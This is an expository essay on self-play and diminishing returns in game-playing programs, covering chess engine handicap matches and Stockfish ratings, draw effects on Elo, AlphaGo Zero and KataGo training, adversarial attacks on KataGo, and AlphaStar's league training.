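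Heinz calculated that at least 1,000 games per match would be necessary, and over several months from December 1999 he played them. He used Fritz 6, one of the best commercial programs of the time, on ordinary PCs. Both sides had the same settings and memory, and they played each opening twice with colours reversed. To check that the openings were fair, Heinz first ran 2,500 games between identical copies, in which White scored 51.4%. The handicap matches came to 14,650 games:

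| Depths (plies) | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo lead | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 | 4.2 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 | 5.6 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 | 4.4 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 66.4% | 118 | 4.0 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 65.6% | 112 | 4.1 |
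| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 64.1% | 101 | 3.8 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 61.9% | 84 | 3.0 |

The Elo figures come from inverting the expected-score formula, which gives a lead of 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score)). A score of 72.5% gives a lead of 169 points and 61.9% gives 84, so the value of an extra ply halved between 7 plies and 12.

This was the first solid evidence that returns diminish per ply and not just per hour. Heinz found with 95% confidence that an extra ply was worth less in the deeper searches he tested than in the shallower ones, but he couldn't determine how quickly its value fell. The data were also consistent with one constant value up to 8 plies and a lower constant value after that, though he thought this very unlikely.

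Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games, and Haworth (2002) re-analysed the results in *Self-play*. The score for 12 plies against 11 was almost unchanged at 61.8%. Heinz had counted each draw as half a win and half a loss, which exaggerates the role of luck. Haworth treated draws as a third kind of result and found, with more than 99.9% confidence, that the score was falling between matches two plies apart. He left open whether it would eventually fall to 50%, where an extra ply would give no advantage.

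The deeper side's losses stayed at around 11% while many of its wins turned into draws. If we compute Elo from wins and losses alone, the lead falls from 301 points at 7 plies to 191 at 12. This is a drop of a little over a third, compared with a half when draws are counted. The Elo formula's treatment of draws therefore explains only part of the decline. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported the same effect with the program Gaviota, whose gain from each doubling fell much more slowly when draws were left out.

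*Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, has a newer and deeper series that gives the gain from each extra ply up to a depth of 18. The gains are erratic below 8 plies, then fall almost steadily, from 191 Elo for 8 plies against 7 to 52 for 18 against 17. The two programs' figures aren't comparable, because a Stockfish ply takes much less work than a Belle ply.

Another kind of experiment found no decline in how often a program changed its preferred move as it searched the same positions deeper. Heinz reports that with the program Crafty the rate held at 15–17% for depths between 9 and 14, and that his own program still changed its choice about 15% of the time at 16 plies. This doesn't contradict the match results, because a new choice isn't necessarily much better than the old one. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster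 games and found that the size of the effect depended on how one-sided the position was and how good the program's evaluation was.

### Stockfish from 2016 to 2026

Handicap matches vary only a program's search, while engine developers also change the program itself. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish on the same processor, so the gains below come from better software, not faster machines. The time controls are 8 seconds, 1 minute, and 2 minutes 24 seconds per game, each with a small addition per move.

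| Version | Released | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2 min 24 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 |
| 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 |
| 10 | November 2018 | 3129 | 3322 | 3393 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 13 | February 2021 | 3363 | 3534 | 3540 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 15 | April 2022 | 3461 | 3605 | 3599 |
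| 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 3522 | 3617 | 3638 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

The biggest step in the table is from version 11 to version 12. In one-minute games it was worth 105 points, as much as the previous three releases together. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, gives a similar estimate, and the Stockfish project expected the new version to win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. (A pair is two games from the same opening, with colours reversed.)

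The step came from a new way of scoring positions. Like earlier engines, Stockfish had used a formula written by people. Version 12 added a small neural network called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type first used in programs for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. A move changes only a piece or two, so the program can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again, which saves time because a search has to score millions of positions. *Useful data* reports that when developers switched this shortcut off in a later version, the engine ran 46% slower and lost about 68 Elo.

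The first networks learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching ahead. Training adjusts a network until it gives nearly the same score without searching. When the engine searches with the new network, it starts from better scores and reaches better conclusions, which can then train another network. Samuel's Alpha had also learned from its own look-ahead, but it could only reweight terms from Samuel's list, whereas the network could learn combinations of pieces that nobody had listed. In 2024 the Stockfish project removed the hand-written formula altogether.

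Stockfish learns partly from another program, so it is not a pure case of a program learning from itself. According to the Stockfish project, the networks for version 18 trained on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a separate program that learned by self-play on the model of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The developers also test proposed changes in actual games, often tens of thousands of them. These games are a very good external check, because the rules of chess determine the results and a network that had only learned to reproduce Leela's mistakes would have a hard time passing.

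This history partly supports Berliner's team. They had said that search couldn't replace improvements to the evaluation, and the largest recent gain came from such an improvement. But they had in mind chess knowledge supplied by people, whereas the network learned from other engines' output.

The figures in the one-minute column barely rise after 2022. The engine gained 117 points in the 19 months from version 12 to version 15, but only 22 in the almost four years from version 15 to version 18. Someone who saw only those numbers would conclude that chess engines had plateaued.

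### How draws compress the scale

At long time controls and from a balanced opening, top engines now draw nearly all their games with each other. This limits how large an Elo lead can be, however much better one engine is. If a share d of the games are draws, the stronger side can score at most 1 − d/2, by winning all the others. Putting that into the Elo formula gives

largest possible lead = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

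If half the games are drawn, an engine can lead its opponent by at most 191 Elo points, even if it never loses. At 90% draws the limit is 35 points, and at 99% it is 3.

Frequent draws limit an engine's Elo lead even when it almost never loses. H. G. Muller illustrated this in the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time* with a case in which one side wins 9.9% of games, loses 0.1% and draws the rest. It wins 99 times for every loss, but its Elo lead is only 34 points. In a test recorded in *Useful data*, Stockfish with eight times the normal thinking time played 1,000 games against Stockfish with the normal time. It won 561, drew 434 and lost 5, for a lead of 218 points. With the same number of draws and no losses, its lead would have been 223 points.

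Testers reduce the number of draws by starting games from unbalanced openings, in which one side already has a clear advantage. The engines play each opening twice, once from each side. Both engines can usually hold a draw from a balanced position, but when the opening is on the edge between a draw and a win, the stronger engine tends to win with the better side and draw with the worse one, scoring one and a half points out of two.

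The choice of openings can decide whether progress seems to be slowing. *Useful data* compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14, released three years earlier. In ten-second games, the newer version led by 108 Elo from balanced openings and by 165 from unbalanced ones. In one-minute games, the lead from balanced openings shrank by a third, to 72, while the lead from unbalanced openings barely changed, at 164. The lead from balanced openings was smaller because so many pairs of games were tied. At one minute, Stockfish 17 won about a hundred of these pairs for each one it lost (13,475 to 131), but it tied 22,234.

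Unbalanced openings raise the limit that draws set on a measured rating lead, but they don't remove it. An engine that always wins with the better side and draws with the worse one scores 75%, which is a lead of 191 Elo points. Stockfish 17 got that result in 81% of its game pairs against Stockfish 14 from unbalanced openings at one minute. To show a much bigger lead over version 14, a future version would have to start winning with the worse side, which no engine can do from some positions.

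The project also measures progress by how much extra time an old version needs to match a newer one. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 in ten-second games and about 16 times as long in one-minute games. The second figure is extrapolated, because the tests gave the old version at most 8 times as long. Draws don't compress this measure, but it can exaggerate progress. If extra time helps the old version less and less, that version needs more of it to make up the same difference in skill. Heinz's diminishing returns therefore account for some of the rise from 6 to 16.

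For the same reason, a forecast about the value of thinking time means little without a time control. In the forum thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Kai Laskos predicted that doubling the thinking time, which then added about 70 Elo, would add 50 by August 2017. His post doesn't give a time control. In Stockfish's tests, eight times the thinking time added about 390 Elo starting from ten-second games (131 per doubling) and 218 starting from one-minute games (73 per doubling). Because the gain varies this much with the time control, the prediction remains undecided.

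### The rating of perfect play

Almost everyone believes that chess is a draw with best play, though this is unproven. If so, no player can beat a perfect one, which seems to imply that ratings have a maximum. People have been trying to estimate that maximum for years.

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the maximum Elo rating at around 4000. He argues that at about that strength an engine can steer any game to a draw, so nobody can gain points from it. This supports the existence of a maximum but not the specific figure of 4000, which Friedel offers as his own estimate. One of his readers recalled estimating about 3800 around 2010, by extrapolating the rise in draws as engines got stronger and had more time, and now thinks 3700 may be closer.

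Laskos reached a similar figure from handicap matches. In the thread *Doubling of time control*, fastgm had played the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself with different amounts of time, in matches of 3,000 games. Laskos extended the trend in the same thread and estimated that at a rating of 3700 to 3800, doubling the time would gain nothing and Komodo would draw every game against itself. That would be a plateau for Komodo, but, as in the tic-tac-toe example, it wouldn't prove that Komodo was playing perfectly.

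Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, estimates the highest possible rating without extrapolating from a trend. In seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he calls a strategy "top-class" if it can expect to score at least 25% against every possible opponent, which corresponds to a deficit of at most 191 Elo points. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, even a perfect player can be rated only about 200 points above it. The maximum would then be no higher than the 3800s, and Regan takes 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range.

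The argument depends entirely on the engine scoring 25% against a perfect player, which it would do by drawing half its games and losing the rest. If it drew only one game in ten, it would score 5%, and the perfect player could be 512 rating points above it. Nobody can run this match to check. Regan adds that the engine would have to vary its moves a little, because an opponent who could predict every move could steer the game into positions the engine misplays.

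Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play from data, but the result is poorly constrained. He measured how often players choose the move that an engine rates best, and extending that trend to 100% agreement gives a rating above 5000. He also measured the average size of players' errors, and extending that trend to zero gives 3193 for games from late 2024. The engine settings he used to judge the moves are only about 3100 to 3200 in strength, and he warns that estimates above 3100 from this data need other support.

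Perfect play also has no single rating, because a drawn position often has several moves that keep the draw. One perfect player might choose the moves that weaker opponents find hardest to answer, while another might trade off the pieces and let them draw. Neither would ever lose from the starting position, but their ratings would be very different.

Whether an engine has reached 4000 depends on the rating list. Elo ratings are relative, so each list has to choose a starting number, and its ratings also depend on which engines play, from which openings and at what speed. Stockfish 18 is rated 3553 to 3665 on the Computer Chess Index. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, has it at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for variants that shuffle the starting positions of the pieces. An engine called Reckless leads the second of these lists with 4101.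 According to the Stockfish project, version 15.1, released in December 2022, was already above 4000 on some lists, so engines had passed that number well before Friedel's article. This hardly refutes Friedel, who had the conventional human scale in mind. Nobody can now place an engine on that scale because, as the project points out, a human would first have to take at least a handful of draws and wins from it.

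Whether chess engines have reached a limit depends on the task. Top engines have little room left to score more points against each other from the normal starting position, where even a better program will mostly draw. If the task is to find good moves in any position, most of the apparent plateau comes from how strength is measured. The Stockfish project reports that version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo over version 18 and won more than three pairs of games for each pair it lost.

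In simple endgames, engines may have come close to perfect play. Computers have worked out the exact result of every position with up to six pieces, and an engine can look up these results in tables during a game. *Useful data* reports that in ten-second games the tables added about 15 Elo for Stockfish 6 to 11 and 2.7 for Stockfish 15. For Stockfish 17.1, the measured effect was −1.3 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.5. The tables therefore no longer give Stockfish a measurable benefit, but this doesn't prove that it plays these endings perfectly, because looking up a result takes a little time, which could cancel out a small gain.

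## Go: self-play without dice or human games

Go has neither dice nor hidden information. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. At the end, each player scores for the area they control, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the higher score wins.

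If Pollack and Blair were right, a program that taught itself Go should have stalled at a low level, even with noise added to its games. Tesauro expected noise to help, but he was less hopeful about Go than about backgammon. The weak 9×9 programs of the 1990s were consistent with both views.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It had started by imitating human experts, so its win didn't settle whether self-play could succeed without human games. In October 2017, DeepMind described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained without any human games.

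### How search improves the network

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. One output is a probability p for every possible move. The other is a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the side to move will lose or win. Training repeats these steps:

1. At each turn the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position the network hasn't scored, gets p and v for that position, and averages v into the value of every move along the way.
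2. The program picks its move according to how many simulations went through each option.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games. It moves p towards π, the share of simulations each move received, and v towards z.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the production of training games.

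Step 4 minimises the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights and the last term discourages large ones. Inside a simulation, the program always follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that took this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P but few simulations.

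Suppose a position has two sensible moves. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, but looking ahead shows that A is worth 0.5 and B 0.6. With c = 1 and those values held fixed, the first 100 simulations split roughly 45 to 55. After 1,600, about 256 have gone to A and 1,344 to B. The training target is therefore 16% for A and 84% for B, so the network learns to give B the higher probability.

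Researchers call this a *policy-improvement step* because it turns one policy, or rule for choosing moves, into a better one. Search can improve on the network because it applies the network to positions several moves later, much as Samuel's Alpha corrected its scores by looking ahead. Training then builds the search's results into the network, and the next search uses the updated network. The final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played its network's first choice. Search was still adding more than 2,000 points, so the network could still learn a lot from it if the network was large enough.

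The step can fail to improve the network if the search leaves some moves untried, as Danihelka, Guez and colleagues pointed out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022). They designed a version that samples moves differently to avoid this. The search and the network could also converge on wrong values. The result z guards against that because it comes from the rules of Go, not from the network.

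### Noise in place of dice

AlphaGo Zero gets its variety from two kinds of randomness. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks each move at random, with probability proportional to the move's number of simulations, so it would play A in the example about one time in six. After that it plays the move with the most simulations. It also adds noise to the search at the current position by averaging the network's move probabilities, weighted three-quarters, with random numbers, weighted one-quarter, that fall mostly on a dozen or so moves.

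The noise matters most for moves to which the network gives almost no probability. If P is 0.0001, the bonus for an untried move after 1,600 simulations is only 0.0001 × 40 = 0.004. An untried move starts with a value of 0, so the search keeps choosing a move worth 0.6 and never tests the untried one. If the noise raises P to 0.02, the bonus becomes 0.8 and the search tries the move. The search soon drops a bad move, but it gives a good one more simulations, and the network's probability for that move rises.

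Adding this noise is very close to what Tesauro had recommended, and it gives the program a way out of the mediocre stable states that Pollack and Blair described. DeepMind's paper includes no run without the noise, so we don't know how strong AlphaGo Zero would have become otherwise. Tesauro's worry about games that never end was easier to address. The program stopped any game that reached a maximum length and scored it.

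### How strong the programs became

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in two separate runs. The first used a network of 20 blocks (small groups of layers) and played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Zero's second run used a 40-block network and played 29 million games in 40 days. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

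DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to all three games. AlphaZero dropped step 5 and always generated games with the latest network.

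| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero (3-day run) | Won 61% |

AlphaZero scored 57.45% in chess, a lead of only 52 Elo points. With 839 draws in 1,000 games, the largest possible lead was 56 points.

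Pollack and Blair's version of the prediction failed. Self-play succeeded in chess and Go, which have no dice, and chess also has the easy draws that they thought a suitable game had to rule out. AlphaZero rediscovered the common human chess openings by itself, though Thrun had doubted that such a program would ever open well. Thrun was probably closer to correct in blaming the early programs' weakness on slow networks and a lack of training time. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. Wu (2019) estimates in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that DeepMind's main run would have taken a single chip about 41 years.

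### Whether the flat curves were a ceiling

In all of these runs, strength rose steeply at first and slowly later on. Part of this slowdown was by design. DeepMind cut AlphaZero's learning rate in steps from 0.2 to 0.0002, so late in training the network's weights, and therefore its play, could change very little. The runs also ended when their allotted training was complete. AlphaGo Zero's second run became much stronger than its first, but it used twice as many blocks and six times as many games, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two made the difference.

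The scaling studies are more useful here because they varied network size systematically. In Jones's Hex experiments, larger networks plateaued at a higher playing strength. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with rotating board sections. With enough training, playing strength followed a power law in the number of network weights. It also followed a power law in compute when network size suited the compute available. From these two laws, they calculated that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far smaller than ideal for the compute DeepMind used. This is a long extrapolation from two small games, but if it is roughly right, DeepMind's curves flattened partly because the networks were too small.

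Jones also found that training can replace search. A network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to perform equally well. Longer search can therefore make up for some of what looks like a limit on a network, though it takes more compute during play.

KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu began at the trading firm Jane Street, is a direct test in Go itself. It follows AlphaZero's general method, but Wu gave the network more to learn from each game. AlphaZero's value estimate learns only from who won each game. If the program lost because a group it had counted as safe died, the result doesn't show which group. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end, so the error shows up where it happened on the board.

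With this and other changes, Wu estimated that KataGo needed about a fifth as much self-play computation to reach roughly professional strength as Leela Zero, a volunteer project that copied DeepMind's method. Jane Street reported that a 19-day run later in 2019 matched ELF OpenGo, Facebook's much larger replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Self-play could therefore achieve more with a given amount of computing than DeepMind's curves showed.

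The public run of KataGo began in November 2020, picking up where Wu's earlier run had stopped, and by November 2026 volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games. The developers have replaced the learner several times along the way:

- In January 2022 a 60-block network took over from a 40-block one. Wu had held it back until then because it wasn't strong enough to justify its cost.
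- A year later, a network with a new design was about as strong as the 60-block one and faster to run.
- A larger version of the new design followed in May 2024, and the developers expected it to be stronger even after allowing for its slower speed.
- In March 2026 a contributor released a strong network trained with a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), mostly on games KataGo already had.
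- In August 2026 the run switched to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than every earlier model.

The highest-rated network in the run is now a transformer, and the developers think training problems are still holding the transformers back. The March network was trained mostly on existing games, so whatever it gained over its predecessors came largely from learning more from old data. This means the games themselves had not been the limit.

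In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, Wu, who posts as lightvector, says that Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of learning, so a flat-looking curve is to be expected here too. At a recent rate of about 408,000 games a week, volunteers would need another five years to double the present total number of games.

The KataGo project warns that its ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks play only each other. The main graph also compares networks at the same number of search steps, which favours large, slow ones. The project estimates that doubling a network's speed is worth around 150 to 250 Elo, so a network that runs half as fast needs a lead of that size on the graph to match the faster one when both have the same time.

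The overall ratings are even less meaningful. In 2021 the top network was rated about 13,200 on a scale that starts from random play. lightvector explains that a lead of 1,150 points means a network wins three in four games against networks that win three in four against others, and so on through six steps, not that anyone observed one network beating another 750 times for each loss. The networks at any step may share a weakness that their games don't reveal.

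### Two stones against the top professional

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which means he had two stones on the board before KataGo made its first move. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo.

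The conditions also helped Shin in other ways. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during his turns. It values the two handicap stones at about 17 points, a lead Shin planned to protect. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by 4.5 points. The last game was mostly a contest over territory, with no fierce fighting in its middle stage, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin attacked at move 80 and gained enough territory to settle the game early.

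PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* overstates the result by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. An amateur had beaten it in even games in 2023, using a trick described below. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, claims more narrowly that Shin was the first professional to beat it in an official game. Players in the forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* had already pointed to a two-stone win by another professional, Choi Cheolhan.

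The match isn't evidence that people have caught up. KataGo still outplayed Shin in both of the games it lost, regaining perhaps 6 points in one and 12 or 13 in the other, gains that would almost certainly have won an even game. Three games is also a very small sample. If Shin's true chance of winning each game were 30%, he would still win at least two of the three about 22% of the time.

Hundreds of Elo points in Go may correspond to only a small improvement in the moves, because a player who reliably gains a few points on the board per game will win nearly every even game. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect player. That guess is folklore, but if it is roughly right, KataGo has little left to gain in points on the board, even if its Elo rating keeps rising.

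KataGo was already familiar with this kind of game. In *KataGo new run*, lightvector says that in some self-play games from an earlier run, the side with more search had to overcome a handicap, so that KataGo would learn to play aggressively from behind. Shin seems to have won with sound, careful play rather than by exploiting a flaw in the program.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Go programs still have weaknesses, however. In 2019, Jane Street described one using problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves strange shapes and races between enormous groups, and as far as the firm knew, every existing program failed almost completely at it.

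Wu trained KataGo for another week, with about 70% of the self-play games starting from positions in the problem. Some of these positions came from human attempts at a solution, but KataGo received no hint about which moves were good. In the last few days it rediscovered one of the oddest moves in the human solution. It also proposed improvements that turned a 3-point win for Black into a 1- or 2-point win for White. Self-play could handle these positions once games started from them. Jane Street suspected that blind spots like this came partly from too little exploration, and left open whether a program could master the problem without starting from human variations.

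A hostile opponent can search for such positions deliberately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. During its search, the program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

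The adversary plays so badly that human amateurs beat it easily. It wins by letting KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo's network keeps rating the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. No set of Elo ratings can represent a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the adversary. Games played between KataGo networks to rate them would never reveal it.

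Tesauro's warning about bad play that looks fine within a narrow range of games applies here in a milder form. KataGo plays ordinary games superbly but makes terrible mistakes in a rare kind of position. The sort of noise AlphaGo Zero used does little to correct this, because it disturbs one move at a time and both sides then return to their usual play, whereas a ring of stones takes many cooperating moves to build. If self-play had a 1-in-50 chance of making each of ten unusual moves, the whole sequence would occur about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. Consistent with this, Neumann and Gros later found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) that AlphaZero-style programs learn positions roughly in order of how often they occur.

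KataGo's developers tried to fix its weakness against rings by starting some training games from positions that contained them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a new adversary against the resulting version, and it won 91% of its games. They also tried nine rounds in which defender and adversary took turns training against each other, but a fresh adversary still won 81% of games against the final defender. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring. The defenders had learned to deal with the rings they had seen in training without learning the general idea, so the weakness came from how they learned as well as from too little exploration.

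The researchers suspected that the type of network might be causing the weakness, because KataGo's relied mainly on passing information step by step between neighbouring points. They trained a transformer by self-play, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games. KataGo's own switch to transformers in 2026 has made it stronger against other versions of itself, but this evidence gives no reason to expect the switch alone to remove the weakness.

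## StarCraft, Diplomacy and Hanabi: games in which plain self-play fell short

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In some other games, a program can keep improving at play with copies of itself without improving at play with anyone else. One cause is cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The other is that in games that reward cooperation, copies of a program may settle on conventions that other players don't share.

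### Cycles

Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors and always switches to whatever beats its latest version. Version 0 plays rock, version 1 paper, version 2 scissors and version 3 rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so ratings based only on those games would climb forever. But version 300 plays rock, just as version 0 did, and an opponent who plays at random scores 50% against every version.

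An old remedy called fictitious play has the learner respond to all its past versions at once. After one round of rock and one of paper, its history is half rock and half paper. Against that mixture, paper scores 75%, scissors 50% and rock 25%, so the learner stays with paper. It switches to scissors only when paper makes up more than two-thirds of its history. The latest version still cycles through the three throws, but each cycle takes longer than the last, and the mixture of all versions approaches one-third of each throw, which no opponent can beat on average.

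Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* when plain self-play needs a remedy. If a game is roughly transitive, with few cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, self-play produces ever stronger players. In a game full of cycles, it isn't clear what getting stronger would mean, because a player's strength depends on the opponent.

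Most real games combine differences in skill with cycles, in which strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that tic-tac-toe, chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 all have the shape of a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling among players at that skill. The top is widest around the middle because players of middling skill have many different styles, each with a weakness that some other style exploits. Near perfect play, few good styles remain and there is less cycling. If this is right, a learner most needs varied opponents while it is improving, and a program that is already very strong can rely more on playing itself.

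### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. It runs in real time, most of the map is hidden, and a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a high level of play in 2019.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on plain self-play. They expected it to cycle among strategies that beat one another, and they thought it would never find many of the good strategies. For example, a program that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly if it tries building them. It will lose more often, so it will learn to stop building them. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make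 an air force worth having.

AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people, first from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of human players. The reinforcement learning that followed penalized the program for straying from the imitation network's choices and, in some games, gave it extra reward for following a building plan taken from a human game.

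To deal with cycles, DeepMind trained a *league* of twelve agents, four for each of the game's three races. Every so often the league stored a frozen copy of an agent as a new opponent, and it collected almost 900 players this way. The agents differed mainly in whom they played:

- The three *main agents* were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against stored players, with extra games against players they had forgotten how to beat.
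- The three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Once one of them could beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or ran out of time, the league stored it and reset it to the imitation network.
- The six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

When a main agent played stored opponents, the league usually chose each one with probability proportional to (1 − p)^k, where p is the agent's chance of beating it and k is a constant. With k = 2, opponents that the agent beats 95%, 80% and 50% of the time would get about 1%, 14% and 85% of the games. Fictitious play chooses all past opponents equally often, so most of the agent's games would have been against players it already beat.

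DeepMind used shorter runs, on one map with one race, to measure how much each component contributed. On the Elo scale used here, a program that does nothing rates 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent rates 418.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| + penalty for straying from imitation | 1,400 |
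| + reward for following human building plans | 1,540 |
| + main exploiters | 1,693 |
| + league exploiters | 1,824 |

In tests on StarCraft, human data added about 1,400 Elo points to AlphaStar's rating, and the exploiter agents added 284. Without human games, the program couldn't match the easiest built-in opponent, although a longer run might have done better. Exploration therefore seems to have been a much bigger obstacle than cycling between strategies.

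Plain self-play also did better in these tests than the case for the league might suggest. Main agents that had learned from human data and then played only current agents reached a rating of 1,519, just 21 points below those that played a mixture of current and past opponents. Training only against past versions was far worse, at 1,143 to 1,273. However, plain self-play led to forgetting. The agents' lowest win rate against any of their earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. An average rating hides this sort of weakness, which an opponent who knows about it can exploit every time.

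In the finished league, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 three-way cycles that included at least one exploiter and around 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters made up three-quarters of the agents in training, which might explain a ratio of 60 to 1 but probably not the observed 15,000 to 1. The main agents had become almost transitive, with newer ones reliably beating older ones. The spinning-top picture would suggest this pattern for the best players in a population.

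AlphaStar played anonymously on the public ladder and finished above 99.8% of ranked players with all three races. It had limits on how fast it could act and saw the map through a camera, as people do. The result didn't prove superhuman play, and each final agent played only 30 games. Because opponents didn't know who they were playing, the test didn't measure whether a person could learn to exploit AlphaStar over many games.

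### Strong play without a league

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, without records of human games. It trained against its current self and a pool of its past versions, with no exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues report that it beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, though with simplified rules, a restricted choice of characters and some hard-coded behaviour. Human knowledge of the game also entered through the rewards. According to Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI used hand-designed rewards throughout the game instead of rewarding only the final result.

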